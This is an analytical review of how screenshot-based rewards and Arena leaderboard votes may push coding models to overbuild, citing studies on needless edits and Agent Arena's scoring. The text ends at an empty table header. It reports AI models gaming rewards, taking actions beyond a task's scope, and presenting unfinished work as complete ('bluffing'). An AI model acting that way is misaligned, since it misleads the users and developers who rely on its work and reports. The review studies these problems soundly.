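The rich page gets the higher reward even though two of its three controls are broken. If the eight pages' rewards average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rich page is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average and the plain one only 0.2, so the algorithm reinforces the rich page about six times as strongly. With these weights, a page whose three controls all fail can match the reward of a page whose controls all work if its screenshot scores only 12.5 points higher out of 100.

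The method improved both looks and function. On the team's own benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's screenshot score rose from 73.3 to 81.9, and its score for working controls rose from 0.67 to 1.04. GPT-5 scored 81.0 and 1.37, so the small model had caught up on looks, but its controls still worked less often.

GPT-5 chose the examples, scored the training pages and judged the final test, so its biases may partly explain the result on looks. That is plausible because Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges favour their own responses 70% more often than people do. But the model also did well with human judges, winning close to half of its comparisons with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 100 requests.

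Xiao and colleagues also trained models with a cruder reward, for which the judge read a page's code but never saw the page. They told this judge to allot 50 points to visual design and only 20 to following the request, and wrote that "we value pages with highly rich design elements more than simple and plain designs". They recommended animated backgrounds, floating effects and text with colour gradients. This reward gave worse results, and the finished models didn't use it. Still, a team that wants richer pages can evidently write that preference into the reward.

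None of this training used votes, but the judge ranks models much as voters do. The team ranked ten well-known models with its benchmark, and the result had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on Design Arena, a separate voting site for web design. A developer who trains a model to score well with this judge can therefore expect it to do well with voters.

### Checking looks is cheaper than checking function

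A judge can see a whole page at once in a screenshot, but checking whether the page works requires clicking through it, which takes much longer. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) considered using agents to try out every website during training, but rejected the idea as too expensive and too unreliable.

Their reward, developed partly during an internship at Alibaba, gives a website zero if it fails to build. Otherwise, an AI judge scores screenshots of the site from 0 to 5. The site earns another 0.1, a fiftieth of the top screenshot score, if it runs without errors, and 0.1 more if the model set out its reasoning in the required format. The error check also misses many faults, such as a button that isn't connected to anything.

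The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with much larger ones on 101 website requests:

| Model | Look (0 to 5) | Functional success | Sites that displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-R1 | 3.94 | 29.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.90 | 57.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.34 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| The 7-billion model before training | 2.73 | 1.6% | 30.6% |

WebGen-R1 scored highest on looks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional success rate was about twice as high. Training improved both the looks and the function of the small model's sites. Before training, it could hardly build a working site. Imitating examples from GPT-4.1 raised its functional success rate to 20%, and the reward then raised it to 29%. The team also tried giving more weight to running without errors, but this tended to make the sites look worse and often didn't make them work better.

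Jiang and colleagues took 119 requests from WebDev Arena's public data to test their model on unfamiliar tasks. They did not train on the votes. Their model again beat GPT-5 on looks, but they couldn't measure function because the Arena data has no tests.

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Tencent, uses a similar reward but also limits length. An AI judge scores screenshots from three moments, to capture some movement, and a page that fails to display gets zero. The reward shrinks once an output passes 12,000 tokens and reaches zero at 14,000. The team added this limit to stop repetition, but it also stops a model from increasing its reward by adding panels indefinitely. The team measured progress on a benchmark whose rankings have a correlation of more than 0.85 with those of WebDev Arena.

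Visual quality also carries the most weight in *CogEvol* (2026), a method for building interactive lessons. One AI judge rates a page's visual quality (weight 0.4), and another rates its content (weight 0.3). The method also tests whether the page responds to input. Producing and checking the pages takes up most of the training time.

Newer work gives more weight to what happens after a click. The rubric in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) compares screenshots from before and after an action. A page that looks stable and responds clearly can score over 90 out of 100 even if the user makes no progress on the task, as long as the page makes the reason understandable. That is sensible for a game that rejects an illegal move. But the judge still evaluates only what appears on screen, so the rubric does not penalize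 code that is far longer than necessary.

### From research to released models

Most of these experiments used small models that few people will ever use. *GLM-5* (2026) is a better guide to what companies do. It is the technical report on a large model from Z.ai, a Chinese company that competes on Code Arena. Z.ai trained the model to make presentation slides in HTML, with rewards at three levels. One level covers how the slide renders in a browser, and the highest covers how it looks. Human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to its predecessor's 67.5% of the time overall, and 65% of the time for looks. So at least one major developer has rewarded visual appeal when training a released model, though for slides rather than apps.

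Kuaishou, another Chinese company, had professional designers blindly rate landing pages, slides and charts that its coding model made from requests in everyday language. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the model ahead of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 in all three categories. The ratings were a test rather than a training reward, but they show that a company can have its own reasons to compete on looks and can measure looks without Arena's voters.

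Companies that reward looks also have to deal with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Z.ai reported examples from its slide training and countered them by measuring slides as the browser displayed them. *AeSlides* (2026) compared rewards from fixed measurements with rewards from AI judges, and found signs of hacking with the judges. Developers can usually trace and fix a flaw in a fixed measurement, but they have a much harder time finding out why an AI judge scored a bad slide highly. *AeSlides* concludes that current AI judges aren't good enough to provide the rewards for slides.

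Developers can reward good front-end work without rewarding decoration. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned each request into a weighted checklist covering looks, content, functions and interaction. A separate program builds and runs the finished app, then checks it against the list. If the app doesn't run, the reward is zero. An unrequested feature, such as a chess clock, earns nothing and lowers the reward if it breaks something on the list.

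Dou and several co-authors did this work as interns at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. Their model met 72.8% of the weighted requirements on a benchmark they built, up from 64.8% before training. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65.1%. Zhipu has therefore been involved in training that rewards visual appeal as well as training that rewards doing what the user asked.

In *AesCode*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) also scored content and looks separately when they trained models to make posters and dashboards. Programs checked the text, tables and charts, while an AI judge answered yes-or-no questions about the design. The team put the scores on a common scale before combining them so that the easy checks wouldn't outweigh the judge's answers. Their larger model improved on both content and design, which suggests that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get attractive pages.

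### Training on the votes themselves

Arena itself has provided the best evidence that a developer can climb a leaderboard by training on votes. *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026) describes how Arena trained image models on 5 million of its users' pairwise votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. The training lifted FLUX.2-dev, an openly available model, to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. Another model, Ideogram 4, overtook every open-source model listed there.

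The company that runs the leaderboard openly used votes from its own site to raise models' rankings on that leaderboard, and presented the work as research. Other developers can learn from it that 5 million votes evidently hold enough information about voters' taste to move a model close to the top.

The same approach would be harder with web apps. An app has to be built and run before anyone can judge it, and much of its quality is hidden, whereas a person can judge nearly all of a picture by looking at it. There are also fewer votes. Code Arena had about 391,000 by June 2026, less than a twelfth of the number used for the image models, and the public set of WebDev Arena votes that includes the apps' code has only 10,501.

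Developers could still use these votes to train a reward model. *BigCodeArena* turned its 4,700 or so votes on code into a public test for such models, with this kind of training in mind. *CriterAlign* (2026) presents an AI judge built to predict people's choices between programs. Its instructions for web tasks give most weight to visual correctness and interactivity, because people put these above code structure and efficiency. A developer who used an accurate judge of this kind to train a model would be rewarding it with little regard for the length or tidiness of its code.

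In July 2026 Arena also introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted. Software that predicts votes well enough for a leaderboard could probably also serve as a training reward, if developers could run it on their models' outputs.

The tools and some of the data for training models on web app votes exist, and Arena shares part of its data with the companies it ranks. Only those companies and Arena are in a position to know whether any of the companies has trained a coding model on web votes.

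### The incentive in 2026

Leads on the web leaderboard don't last long. On 9 January 2026, an Anthropic model led Code Arena with about 1,511 points. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,654, and Z.ai's openly licensed GLM-5.2 had 1,593, about 80 points more than January's leader.

This pace is another reason not to treat a jump in rank as a sign of tuning. The 143 points between January's leader and Claude Fable 5 are almost as many as Gemini gained in May 2025, and models improved in many ways over those months. The comparison is rough because Arena recalculates its scores as models join and votes come in. The pace also means that a company has to keep improving the web apps its models build to hold its rank, and if voters like rich apps, making them richer is one way to do that.

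Arena earns money from this competition. It launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025, and Constantin reported that the service's revenue more than tripled from December 2025 to June 2026. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income, unlike subscription income, depends on how much customers use the service. Labs pay by the number of battles, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, while the millions of people who vote are unpaid. Investors valued the company at $600 million in May 2025 and at $3.1 billion in October 2026, when it raised another $200 million.

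Arena is paid per battle, so it has a reason to welcome companies that test many versions of a model, since each version needs its own battles. A strict limit on private variants, which critics have asked for, could reduce its revenue. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Arena favours paying customers in its rankings, and suspicion that it did would hurt its business.

Arena's paid service may also influence training more than its public ranking does, because a company can't tell from its rank what to change. Arena sells detailed analysis of how a model performs with its users. If a lab learns from that analysis that its apps lose on visual polish, it can train for polish without using any votes as training data.

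## Does training for these votes make coding agents overbuild?

No study has yet tested whether overbuilding learned from web app votes carries over to everyday code edits, but researchers have measured how much needless code agents add to existing programs. Agents do overbuild, though less than the size of their changes suggests, and many of the additions are of a kind that an Arena voter would never see.

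### How much needless code do agents write?

Needless code is easiest to measure when the smallest possible fix is known in advance. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke 400 short, working Python functions in one or two places each and asked AI models to repair them. Each repair required changing at most two lines, and half required changing a single token.

In one example, a one-line change fixed the bug, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both versions passed the same five tests. Across all models and settings, working repairs changed about a fifth of the function beyond what the fix required. A programmer checked 100 of the larger edits. Of the clear cases, 82% contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

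Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 largest edits into overlapping types:

| What the model did | Share of the largest edits |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64% |
| Solved the task again from scratch | 63% |
| Changed what the function returns or affects | 35% |
| Added features, such as plots or reports | 24% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3% |

Results from whole software projects are more mixed. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes to existing code) by 18 models. All the models worked through GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent owned by Microsoft, which employs all three researchers. The researchers split each patch into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

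On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the extra edits were to test files and 13% were to documentation, which many reviewers would welcome, and only 21% were to code. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'.

The comparison with developers depends on the measure, because a block that isn't needed to pass the tests may still handle a case they don't cover. Goel and colleagues also used a broader check, which counts a block as needed if it produces the same behaviour as the developer's patch. On that check, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. The check favours the developers because their own patches set the standard, so the fair answer is probably between the two results.

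Agents' unneeded code usually changes what the program does. In the behavioural checks, 89% of the unneeded blocks did so, for example by raising or hiding an error on certain inputs, so a reviewer has to read them. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly ask for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits. About a fifth of the blocks were unneeded there, for both agents and developers.

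On GitHub, where many programmers share code, someone who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of people's, and size was among the reasons for rejection. A larger study of about 110,000 pull requests, reviewed in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found that agents change more code than people do and that projects keep less of the agents' code. People choose which jobs to give agents, so neither study compares exactly the same kinds of work.

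Anthropic has warned in its prompting guide for Claude that some models tend to overengineer by adding extra files and unrequested abstractions, and it suggests wording to limit this. In the same guide, it has advised users who want a fuller web front end to ask for more features, hover effects and animations. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which studies how code deteriorates as agents keep extending it, also includes a prompt with an instruction to minimise abnormal defensive checks. If some users have to ask a model for less and others have to ask for more, its default is partly a compromise between them, and the advice is little evidence of where that default came from.

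### From a vote to an unwanted edit

For web app votes to cause overbuilding in ordinary programming, four things have to be true.

1. Voters choose apps with visible additions, even when a plainer app does the job. The evidence for this is suggestive, but nobody has tested it with apps that differ only in their extras.
2. Developers train coding models on those votes, or on a substitute that ranks apps in a similar way. Researchers have published methods that use such substitutes, but the public evidence on the best-known commercial models is limited to a press report about xAI and Google's own announcements.
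3. The training makes the model's apps more elaborate. Screenshot rewards have made small models' pages score higher for looks, but the teams did not count features that the user hadn't requested.
4. The model then adds more when someone asks for a small change to an existing program. This step is an assumption.

The fourth step is a large inference because the two kinds of work differ so much. In November 2026, the sample prompts on Arena's front page included requests for a landing page, a dashboard, a browser game and an online shop. All of the prompts start something new, so the model has no existing code to preserve. A model trained on votes for such work might learn to add more everywhere, or only when it starts with an empty folder.

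An editing habit learned in training can carry over to a new setting. Zhu and colleagues trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to make minimal repairs to Python code they had deliberately broken, then tested the models on real bugs in another language, Java. The 4-billion-parameter model changed 35 tokens per repair on average, down from 52, while its success rate barely changed (7.0% against 7.4%). A small add-on to the model produced most of the effect, and the researchers concluded that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new skill.

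If training can teach restraint this easily, it can probably teach the opposite too. But the Java test still involved fixing bugs. Going from building a new landing page to fixing a bug in someone else's accounting software is a bigger change, and the Java result doesn't show that a habit would carry over.

### Other causes, and how to tell them apart

If training for web votes were a major cause of overbuilding, agents should mostly add things users can see, such as panels, effects and controls. These additions should be most common in interface code, and a model tuned for the web leaderboard should add more than an otherwise identical model without that tuning. At least four other causes could make agents overbuild, and each would lead to a different pattern of additions.

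#### A general taste for thorough answers

Developers have trained chat models on people's preferences for years, and people often prefer longer answers. If models learned to be thorough from this data, they would probably pad everything they write, including documentation and backend code, and would probably have done so before web app votes existed.

Both predictions hold up fairly well. On SWE-bench Verified, tests and documentation make up about three quarters of the extra edits, and few voters on a web board would notice either. Overbuilding also predates the board. Zhu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was already competing on WebDev Arena in the board's first month, so its makers can't have trained it on the board's votes. Its working repairs still made unnecessary changes to about 13% of the function.

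Defensive checks are harder to interpret. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, meaning validation, protective code and backups that continue after the agent has already dealt with a risk. Voters can't see an input check, but they do notice the crashes it may prevent, so votes could indirectly encourage this kind of code.

#### Rewards for passing tests

If developers use reinforcement learning to reward code only for passing its tests, a 60-line repair earns as much as a one-line repair. Needless code should then appear wherever tests decide the reward, even in programs with no visual interface, and there should be less of it once the reward also accounts for the size of the edit.

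Zhu and colleagues tested the second prediction with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For a repair that passed the tests, the reward was:

**Reward = 0.1 − excess edit**

The excess edit is the share of the function that the model changed beyond the smallest fix. A failed repair received a reward of −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. The model trained with this reward had an average excess of 0.050 in its working repairs. The model trained on correctness alone averaged 0.189, almost four times as much, and solved slightly fewer tasks.

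That is good evidence that a reward for correctness leaves bulky edits in place. It doesn't show that the reward caused them, because the model may have been making bulky edits before this stage of training. Of the suspected causes, the correctness reward is the only one that anyone has tested by changing the training reward and then counting needless edits, and that test didn't involve a leaderboard.

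Training against tests could also explain why agents write so many tests of their own, since a model that checks its work is more likely to pass hidden tests. The tests agents write are often useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%.

#### Instructions from the product

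The company behind a coding product writes the model's standing instructions and sets how often the model stops to ask the user. If these choices cause overbuilding, the same model should overbuild more in some products than in others, and its behavior should change as soon as the company edits the instructions. Training for votes would instead make the model tend to overbuild in every product.

The product an agent runs in does affect how often it goes beyond its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents take actions outside the scope of a harmless task, which is related to overbuilding but includes more than code. The study covered about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six underlying models, according to a review that summarises it, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Products that let the agent proceed freely had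 much higher rates of out-of-scope actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. In Claude Code, removing one explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate from 0% to 17.1%.

Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because all 18 models in Goel and colleagues' study ran in the same product. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of the SWE-bench tasks, about 81%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Sonnet left 0.34. A difference that large must come mostly from the models, though any part of their training could have caused it.

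#### Users who like the additions

Perhaps agents add things because their users like the result. If so, we would expect users to keep the additions, which would then not count as overbuilding.

People do seem pleased with agents' code at first. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contain more redundant code than people's, mainly new code that does the same job as existing code. Reviewers were still less negative about the agents' work. The large GitHub study found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests faster on average, but the code was less likely to last.

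Quick approval followed by early replacement is roughly what one would expect if people judge code by how plausible it looks. Web votes have the same weakness, since voters decide before they have used the app for long. But the GitHub evidence comes from ordinary work that involved no leaderboard. A company could teach its models to overbuild without using Arena at all, by training them on which changes its own customers accept.

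#### Which cause fits best?

These causes can work together, so web votes may add to a habit that began elsewhere. Existing measurements are poorly suited to detecting that contribution. SWE-bench Verified and Zhu and colleagues' functions are entirely in Python, while a model tuned on web apps would be most likely to overbuild in interface code. Neither test was designed to detect an agent that redesigns a page when asked to move a button.

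For the kind of code these studies cover, a general preference for thoroughness and rewards that ignore code size explain more of the overbuilding than web votes do. Both account for tests, documentation and defensive checks in programs that have no visual interface. Features such as plots and reports, which appear in 24% of the largest edits, are the closest match to what voters are thought to like, but a model could have learned to add them from any preference data.

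### Do the best web models also make mergeable changes?

If training to win web votes made models overbuild, the models at the top of the web board should do badly when maintainers judge their code changes. The most relevant test is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks from their own projects, along with criteria for whether they would merge the result (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

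Some of the criteria check scope directly. They can forbid changes to certain files, cap the number of changed lines, or have an AI judge check that a change stays within one function. A maintainer can mark any criterion as blocking. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, so an agent that solves the problem but rewrites half the project can get no points. A solution that passes every blocking criterion earns a weighted share of the available points.

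Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its launch post compared eight models on the old and new versions:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
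| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition trained SWE-2, so it is scoring its own model against its competitors' models. Epoch AI, a research group, also lists FrontierCode 1.1 scores, but it takes them from Cognition rather than measuring them independently.

Anthropic does well on both kinds of test, so a company can evidently please web voters and still produce models that make few unnecessary changes to existing code. In early August 2026, its Claude Opus 5 led Arena's web development board with 1,705 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its newer Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 at launch. Zhu and colleagues also found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a high success rate and made small edits, while the excess edits of GPT-5.5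 at a high reasoning setting were more than four times as large.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looks at first like the opposite case, a model that builds beautiful apps but writes patches that can't be merged. It took first place on the web board in mid-July, as IT之家 reported, and was second in early August with 1,676 points, but it came last of the eight models on FrontierCode 2.0.

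The details don't support that reading. On version 1.1, which already had scope checks, Kimi was only about ten points behind the leader. Its score fell by more than half on version 2.0, which puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. A model would lose points there for doing too little or for making more mistakes on larger tasks. Goel and colleagues measured unneeded code directly and found no significant difference between Kimi K3 and human developers on SWE-bench Verified.

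A model can also score low on FrontierCode for reasons unrelated to size. In one task Lu and colleagues describe, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output was the same, but the maintainer considered the code fragile and had made this a blocking criterion. Cognition would have to publish the scope results separately for FrontierCode to be usable for ranking models by restraint.

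Google's record is less reassuring than Anthropic's. The company advertised its rise on WebDev Arena in 2025. Of the 18 models in Goel and colleagues' study, only three, all later Gemini Flash models, left significantly more unneeded code than developers did on SWE-bench Verified. But the model Google advertised was a Pro, and Flash is its faster, cheaper line. No public evidence links the Flash models' unneeded code to training on web apps.

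#### Why success on both tests doesn't settle it

More capable models tend to do better at everything, which can hide any harm from tuning for votes. Suppose a new model's general ability raises its FrontierCode score by 20 points, and tuning for web votes lowers it by 5. The model still gains 15 points and may lead both rankings, although it would have scored higher on FrontierCode without the tuning. A comparison between companies could miss a loss of this size, though it can rule out a trade-off so severe that no model does well on both.

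SWE-2 offers a better comparison because Cognition built it by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning. Cognition reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that this raised the model's FrontierCode 1.1 score from 44.2% to 50.0%. SWE-2 is also about six points ahead on version 2.0. If Arena's voters compared web apps from the two models and rated SWE-2's clearly lower, that would suggest the extra training had made its apps less visually appealing. If SWE-2 did as well or better, a strict trade-off would look less likely. Either result would be only a hint, because Cognition changed many things at once.

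How much a model builds may also depend on how much the request specifies. FrontierCode gives the agent an existing project and the maintainers' rules on testing and style, while a one-line request for a landing page specifies almost nothing. The same model could add little beyond the request in the first case and a lot in the second, and many users would want it to.

Users can partly reduce overbuilding by asking for smaller changes. When Zhu and colleagues told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. However, Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on whole projects in which asking for minimal changes barely helped. When they had models justify each part of their finished patches and remove what they couldn't justify, the models found only about 36% of the unneeded code.

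Measurements may work better than general requests. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received complexity measurements of their code while they worked. They rewrote most of the functions flagged in the feedback, and the code became simpler without becoming less correct. Agents can evidently write simpler code than they do by default, so lack of ability is not the main obstacle.

### The missing experiment

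The direct test is to train copies of one model with and without web app votes, then give them the same small editing jobs. A university group could probably do this with an open model of a few billion parameters, the size used in much of the research on web page rewards. The public WebDev Arena votes that come with code could provide initial data for training the reward model.

Two copies would not be enough. If the copy trained on votes overbuilt, the cause might be the votes or simply a lot of practice at making web apps. The experiment therefore needs at least three versions, each with the same amount of extra training:

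- The first practises on web app requests, with a reward model trained on votes.
- The second practises on the same requests, but its reward comes from a checklist of what the user asked for.
- The third practises on programming tasks unrelated to the web, with a reward for passing tests.

The researchers would first have to check that people prefer the first version's web apps. If they don't, the training didn't teach it what voters like, and finding no overbuilding wouldn't show whether training for votes causes it.

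Next, each version should do a set of editing jobs twice, once with a plain request and once with an instruction to change as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues' 400 broken functions would supply cases with a known smallest fix, and Goel and colleagues' method of removing one block at a time would work for whole projects. The researchers should add small changes to existing web apps, such as moving a button or correcting a date format, because the habit is most likely to carry over there. Programmers who don't know which version made an edit would read the request and count the additions that were neither requested nor necessary.

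The number of jobs determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose the checklist version makes an unrequested addition in 20% of its edits. If the version trained on votes does so in 30%, a test with 400 jobs would detect the difference about nine times out of ten. If it does so in 24%, the same test would detect the difference just over a quarter of the time. Training results also vary by chance, so the researchers would need to train each version several times before they could attribute a small difference to the votes.

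| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The version trained on votes adds more than the other two on every kind of job | Web votes can cause general overbuilding |
| It adds more only when it edits web apps | The habit carries over, but stays within front-end work |
| It adds more after a plain request but not after an instruction to change little | Votes shift a default that users can reverse |
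| Both web versions add more than the third | Practice at building apps matters more than votes |
| All three add about the same, although people prefer the first version's apps | Voters' taste doesn't carry over to small edits, at least in this model |

A positive result would show that web votes can cause overbuilding, but finding out whether this happened to any released model would still require the companies' training records. A negative result from a small model might not hold for a much larger one with far more post-training. A company with a model on the web board could run the same comparison on its own model by leaving the web app rewards out of one training run.

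## Do Arena's newer agent rankings still reward elaborate work?

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do on users' own tasks instead of by votes between two outputs. The user works with one agent in one long conversation, sometimes for hundreds of turns. The agent can search the web, write files, make images and run commands. Arena picks the model at random when the session starts and doesn't reveal which one it picked.

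Users see no rival output, so a richer app loses the advantage it probably gets from side-by-side comparison. Many users also have more at stake than a voter trying out a sample prompt, and those who keep the code have a reason to care how much of it there is. The heaviest sessions Arena lists include a film watchlist that the user hosts at home, a schedule site for televised sport and an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. Users can also connect a GitHub project, and the agent then works on a copy and opens a pull request for them to review.

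The web development board still uses pairwise votes rather than this method, as do most of Arena's leaderboards, according to Arena's help pages. The agent rankings therefore give developers a second incentive without removing the one that pairwise votes create.

### How a session becomes a score

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so over many sessions each model should get a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, and of patient and impatient users. The GitHub studies of agents' pull requests did not use random assignment.

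Arena calls each measure of success a signal. On each signal, a model's score is its effect compared with the average model:

**Effect of model M = average outcome with M − average outcome across all models**

For the second term, Arena typically gives every model equal weight, however many sessions it had. Each model's average outcome gives more weight to recent sessions than to old ones.

In an invented example with three models and equally weighted sessions, the signal is whether the user confirmed that the job was a success:

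| Model | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 70% | +10 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 50% | −10 |

The average of the three rates is 60%, and each model's effect is its rate minus that average. On a second signal, praise, A succeeds in 40% of its tasks and B and C each succeed in 55%. The average is 50%, so A's effect is −10 and B and C each have an effect of +5. A model's headline score is the average of its effects, which is +2.5 for B, 0 for A and −2.5 for C. B ranks first even though A completed the largest share of its tasks.

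Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on its agent leaderboard on 13 August, at +12.19%, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol second, at +10.86%, based on almost 1.8 million sessions with 49 models. Differences further down can be much larger. In the first ranking, Arena put xAI's Grok 4.3 at −25.1%.

Random assignment can't make up for missing feedback. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 out of 100 users, but one produces showier work. With the plainer model, 20 satisfied users and 20 dissatisfied ones click a feedback button, so its approval rate is 50%. With the showier model, 40 satisfied users and 20 dissatisfied ones click, so its approval rate is 67%, even though it satisfied no more users. If silence counted as failure, the rates would be 20% and 40%, and the showier model would still rank higher.

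The system can also switch to another model mid-session if a reply is likely to fail. This helps the user, but it makes the models harder to compare in the sessions where the first model was doing worst.

### Would any of the signals count against an extra feature?

Agent Arena began with five signals. In the revised index of 18 November 2026, Arena renamed two of them and dropped a third.

| Signal | What Arena measures | Likely effect of an unrequested feature |
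|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success, now called task completion | The user's final approval or disapproval of a task | Small, unless the feature delights the user or spoils the result |
| Praise against complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers explicit complaints | Positive if it impresses the user, negative if it annoys them enough to say so |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's response to a correction satisfies the user | None until the user objects |
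| Bash recovery, now called bash reliability | How well the agent avoids or recovers from its own errors in typed commands | Small, as long as the extra code runs |
| Invented tools, dropped in November | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | None |

Praise is the easiest signal for an extra feature to raise. Arena gives "looks great" as an example of praise. If a user compliments an app's charts and its colours, then complains about a login page they never wanted, the task counts as a success because praise outnumbers complaints two to one. The complaint would affect this signal only if the user made at least one more.

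Steerability could even reward overbuilding. Suppose users correct a model ten times on difficult points and it fixes six, for a rate of 60%. A second model does equally well on those ten corrections but also adds ten panels that users ask it to remove. Removing a panel is easy, so it succeeds with nine of them, which brings its rate to 15 out of 20, or 75%. It scores higher because it added unwanted panels and then removed most of them. It may lose some of this gain on praise, but only if users explicitly complain as well as ask for the change.

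Under the November definition, the agent's next response after the correction counts as a success if the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent, and as a failure if the user rejects it or the exchange makes no progress.

Arena's help page defines bash reliability in two ways. One counts the commands that fail because of the agent's own error, and the other counts the retries the agent needs to get back to a working command. A larger program gives the agent more chances to make mistakes but also more commands that succeed, so neither definition clearly penalizes larger programs.

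All the signals have equal weight in the headline score, so dropping the one for invented tools raised the share that depends on users' reactions from three fifths to three quarters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a habit of adding features improves a model's effect on praise by 8 points and on task completion by 2, worsens its effect on commands by 2, and leaves steerability unchanged. The model's headline score would rise by 2 points under the present index and by 1.6 under the old one. Even the smaller rise is more than the gap between first and second place in August.

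These signals should still restrain agents better than a quick vote does when someone is changing an existing project. A user who asks to have a button moved and gets a redesigned page will probably notice, object and perhaps press the disapprove button. They are much less likely to notice a duplicate function or a needless fallback in a file they never open. None of the four signals records whether the user merged the pull request or measures whether the code was necessary. Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 can measure whether code was necessary. Arena already tracks other behaviours that don't yet count towards the score.

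### Users hand over the job, then take control back

In one week, Agent Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, and debugging was another 8.9%. The agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code that week, or roughly 1,000 lines per coding session. This total is based on successful file writes, so a file that an agent wrote twice probably counts twice. The total also doesn't measure how many of those lines anyone needed.

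In most opening messages, users hand over a whole job instead of asking for advice. Arena describes the typical attitudes as "build this deliverable" and "operate autonomously". After the first response, users take back control far more often than they give the agent more freedom.

Users would take control like this if agents did too much on the first attempt, but also after an ordinary mistake or once a first version had shown them what they wanted. Arena doesn't report how often users asked an agent to remove something. BigCodeArena users mostly asked for more features in their later messages, which is consistent with Arena's finding, because a user who specifies the next feature is also taking control.

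The most common shortfall Arena describes is too little work. When the first message asks for several things, agents usually cover all of them, and when they don't, they typically leave one part unfinished. Less often, an agent presents unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". An extra feature might make a missing one harder to spot, but Arena has not reported whether extra and missing features tend to occur together.

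The opening message is the least restrictive part of the conversation, so a developer who collects only opening messages and first replies would get many broad requests and few of the limits that users set later. A model trained on that data could learn to build a lot at the start but get little practice at making one small change to what it built.

### Extra effort raises the score, and its cost doesn't lower it

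In August 2026 Arena added the cost of a task to its agent board, but as a separate figure that doesn't affect a model's rank. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers more than a million coding sessions with 69 models, makes it possible to compare the same model at different effort settings. A higher setting lets the model do more work before it finishes. These are the figures for 22 November:

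| Model and effort setting | Index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
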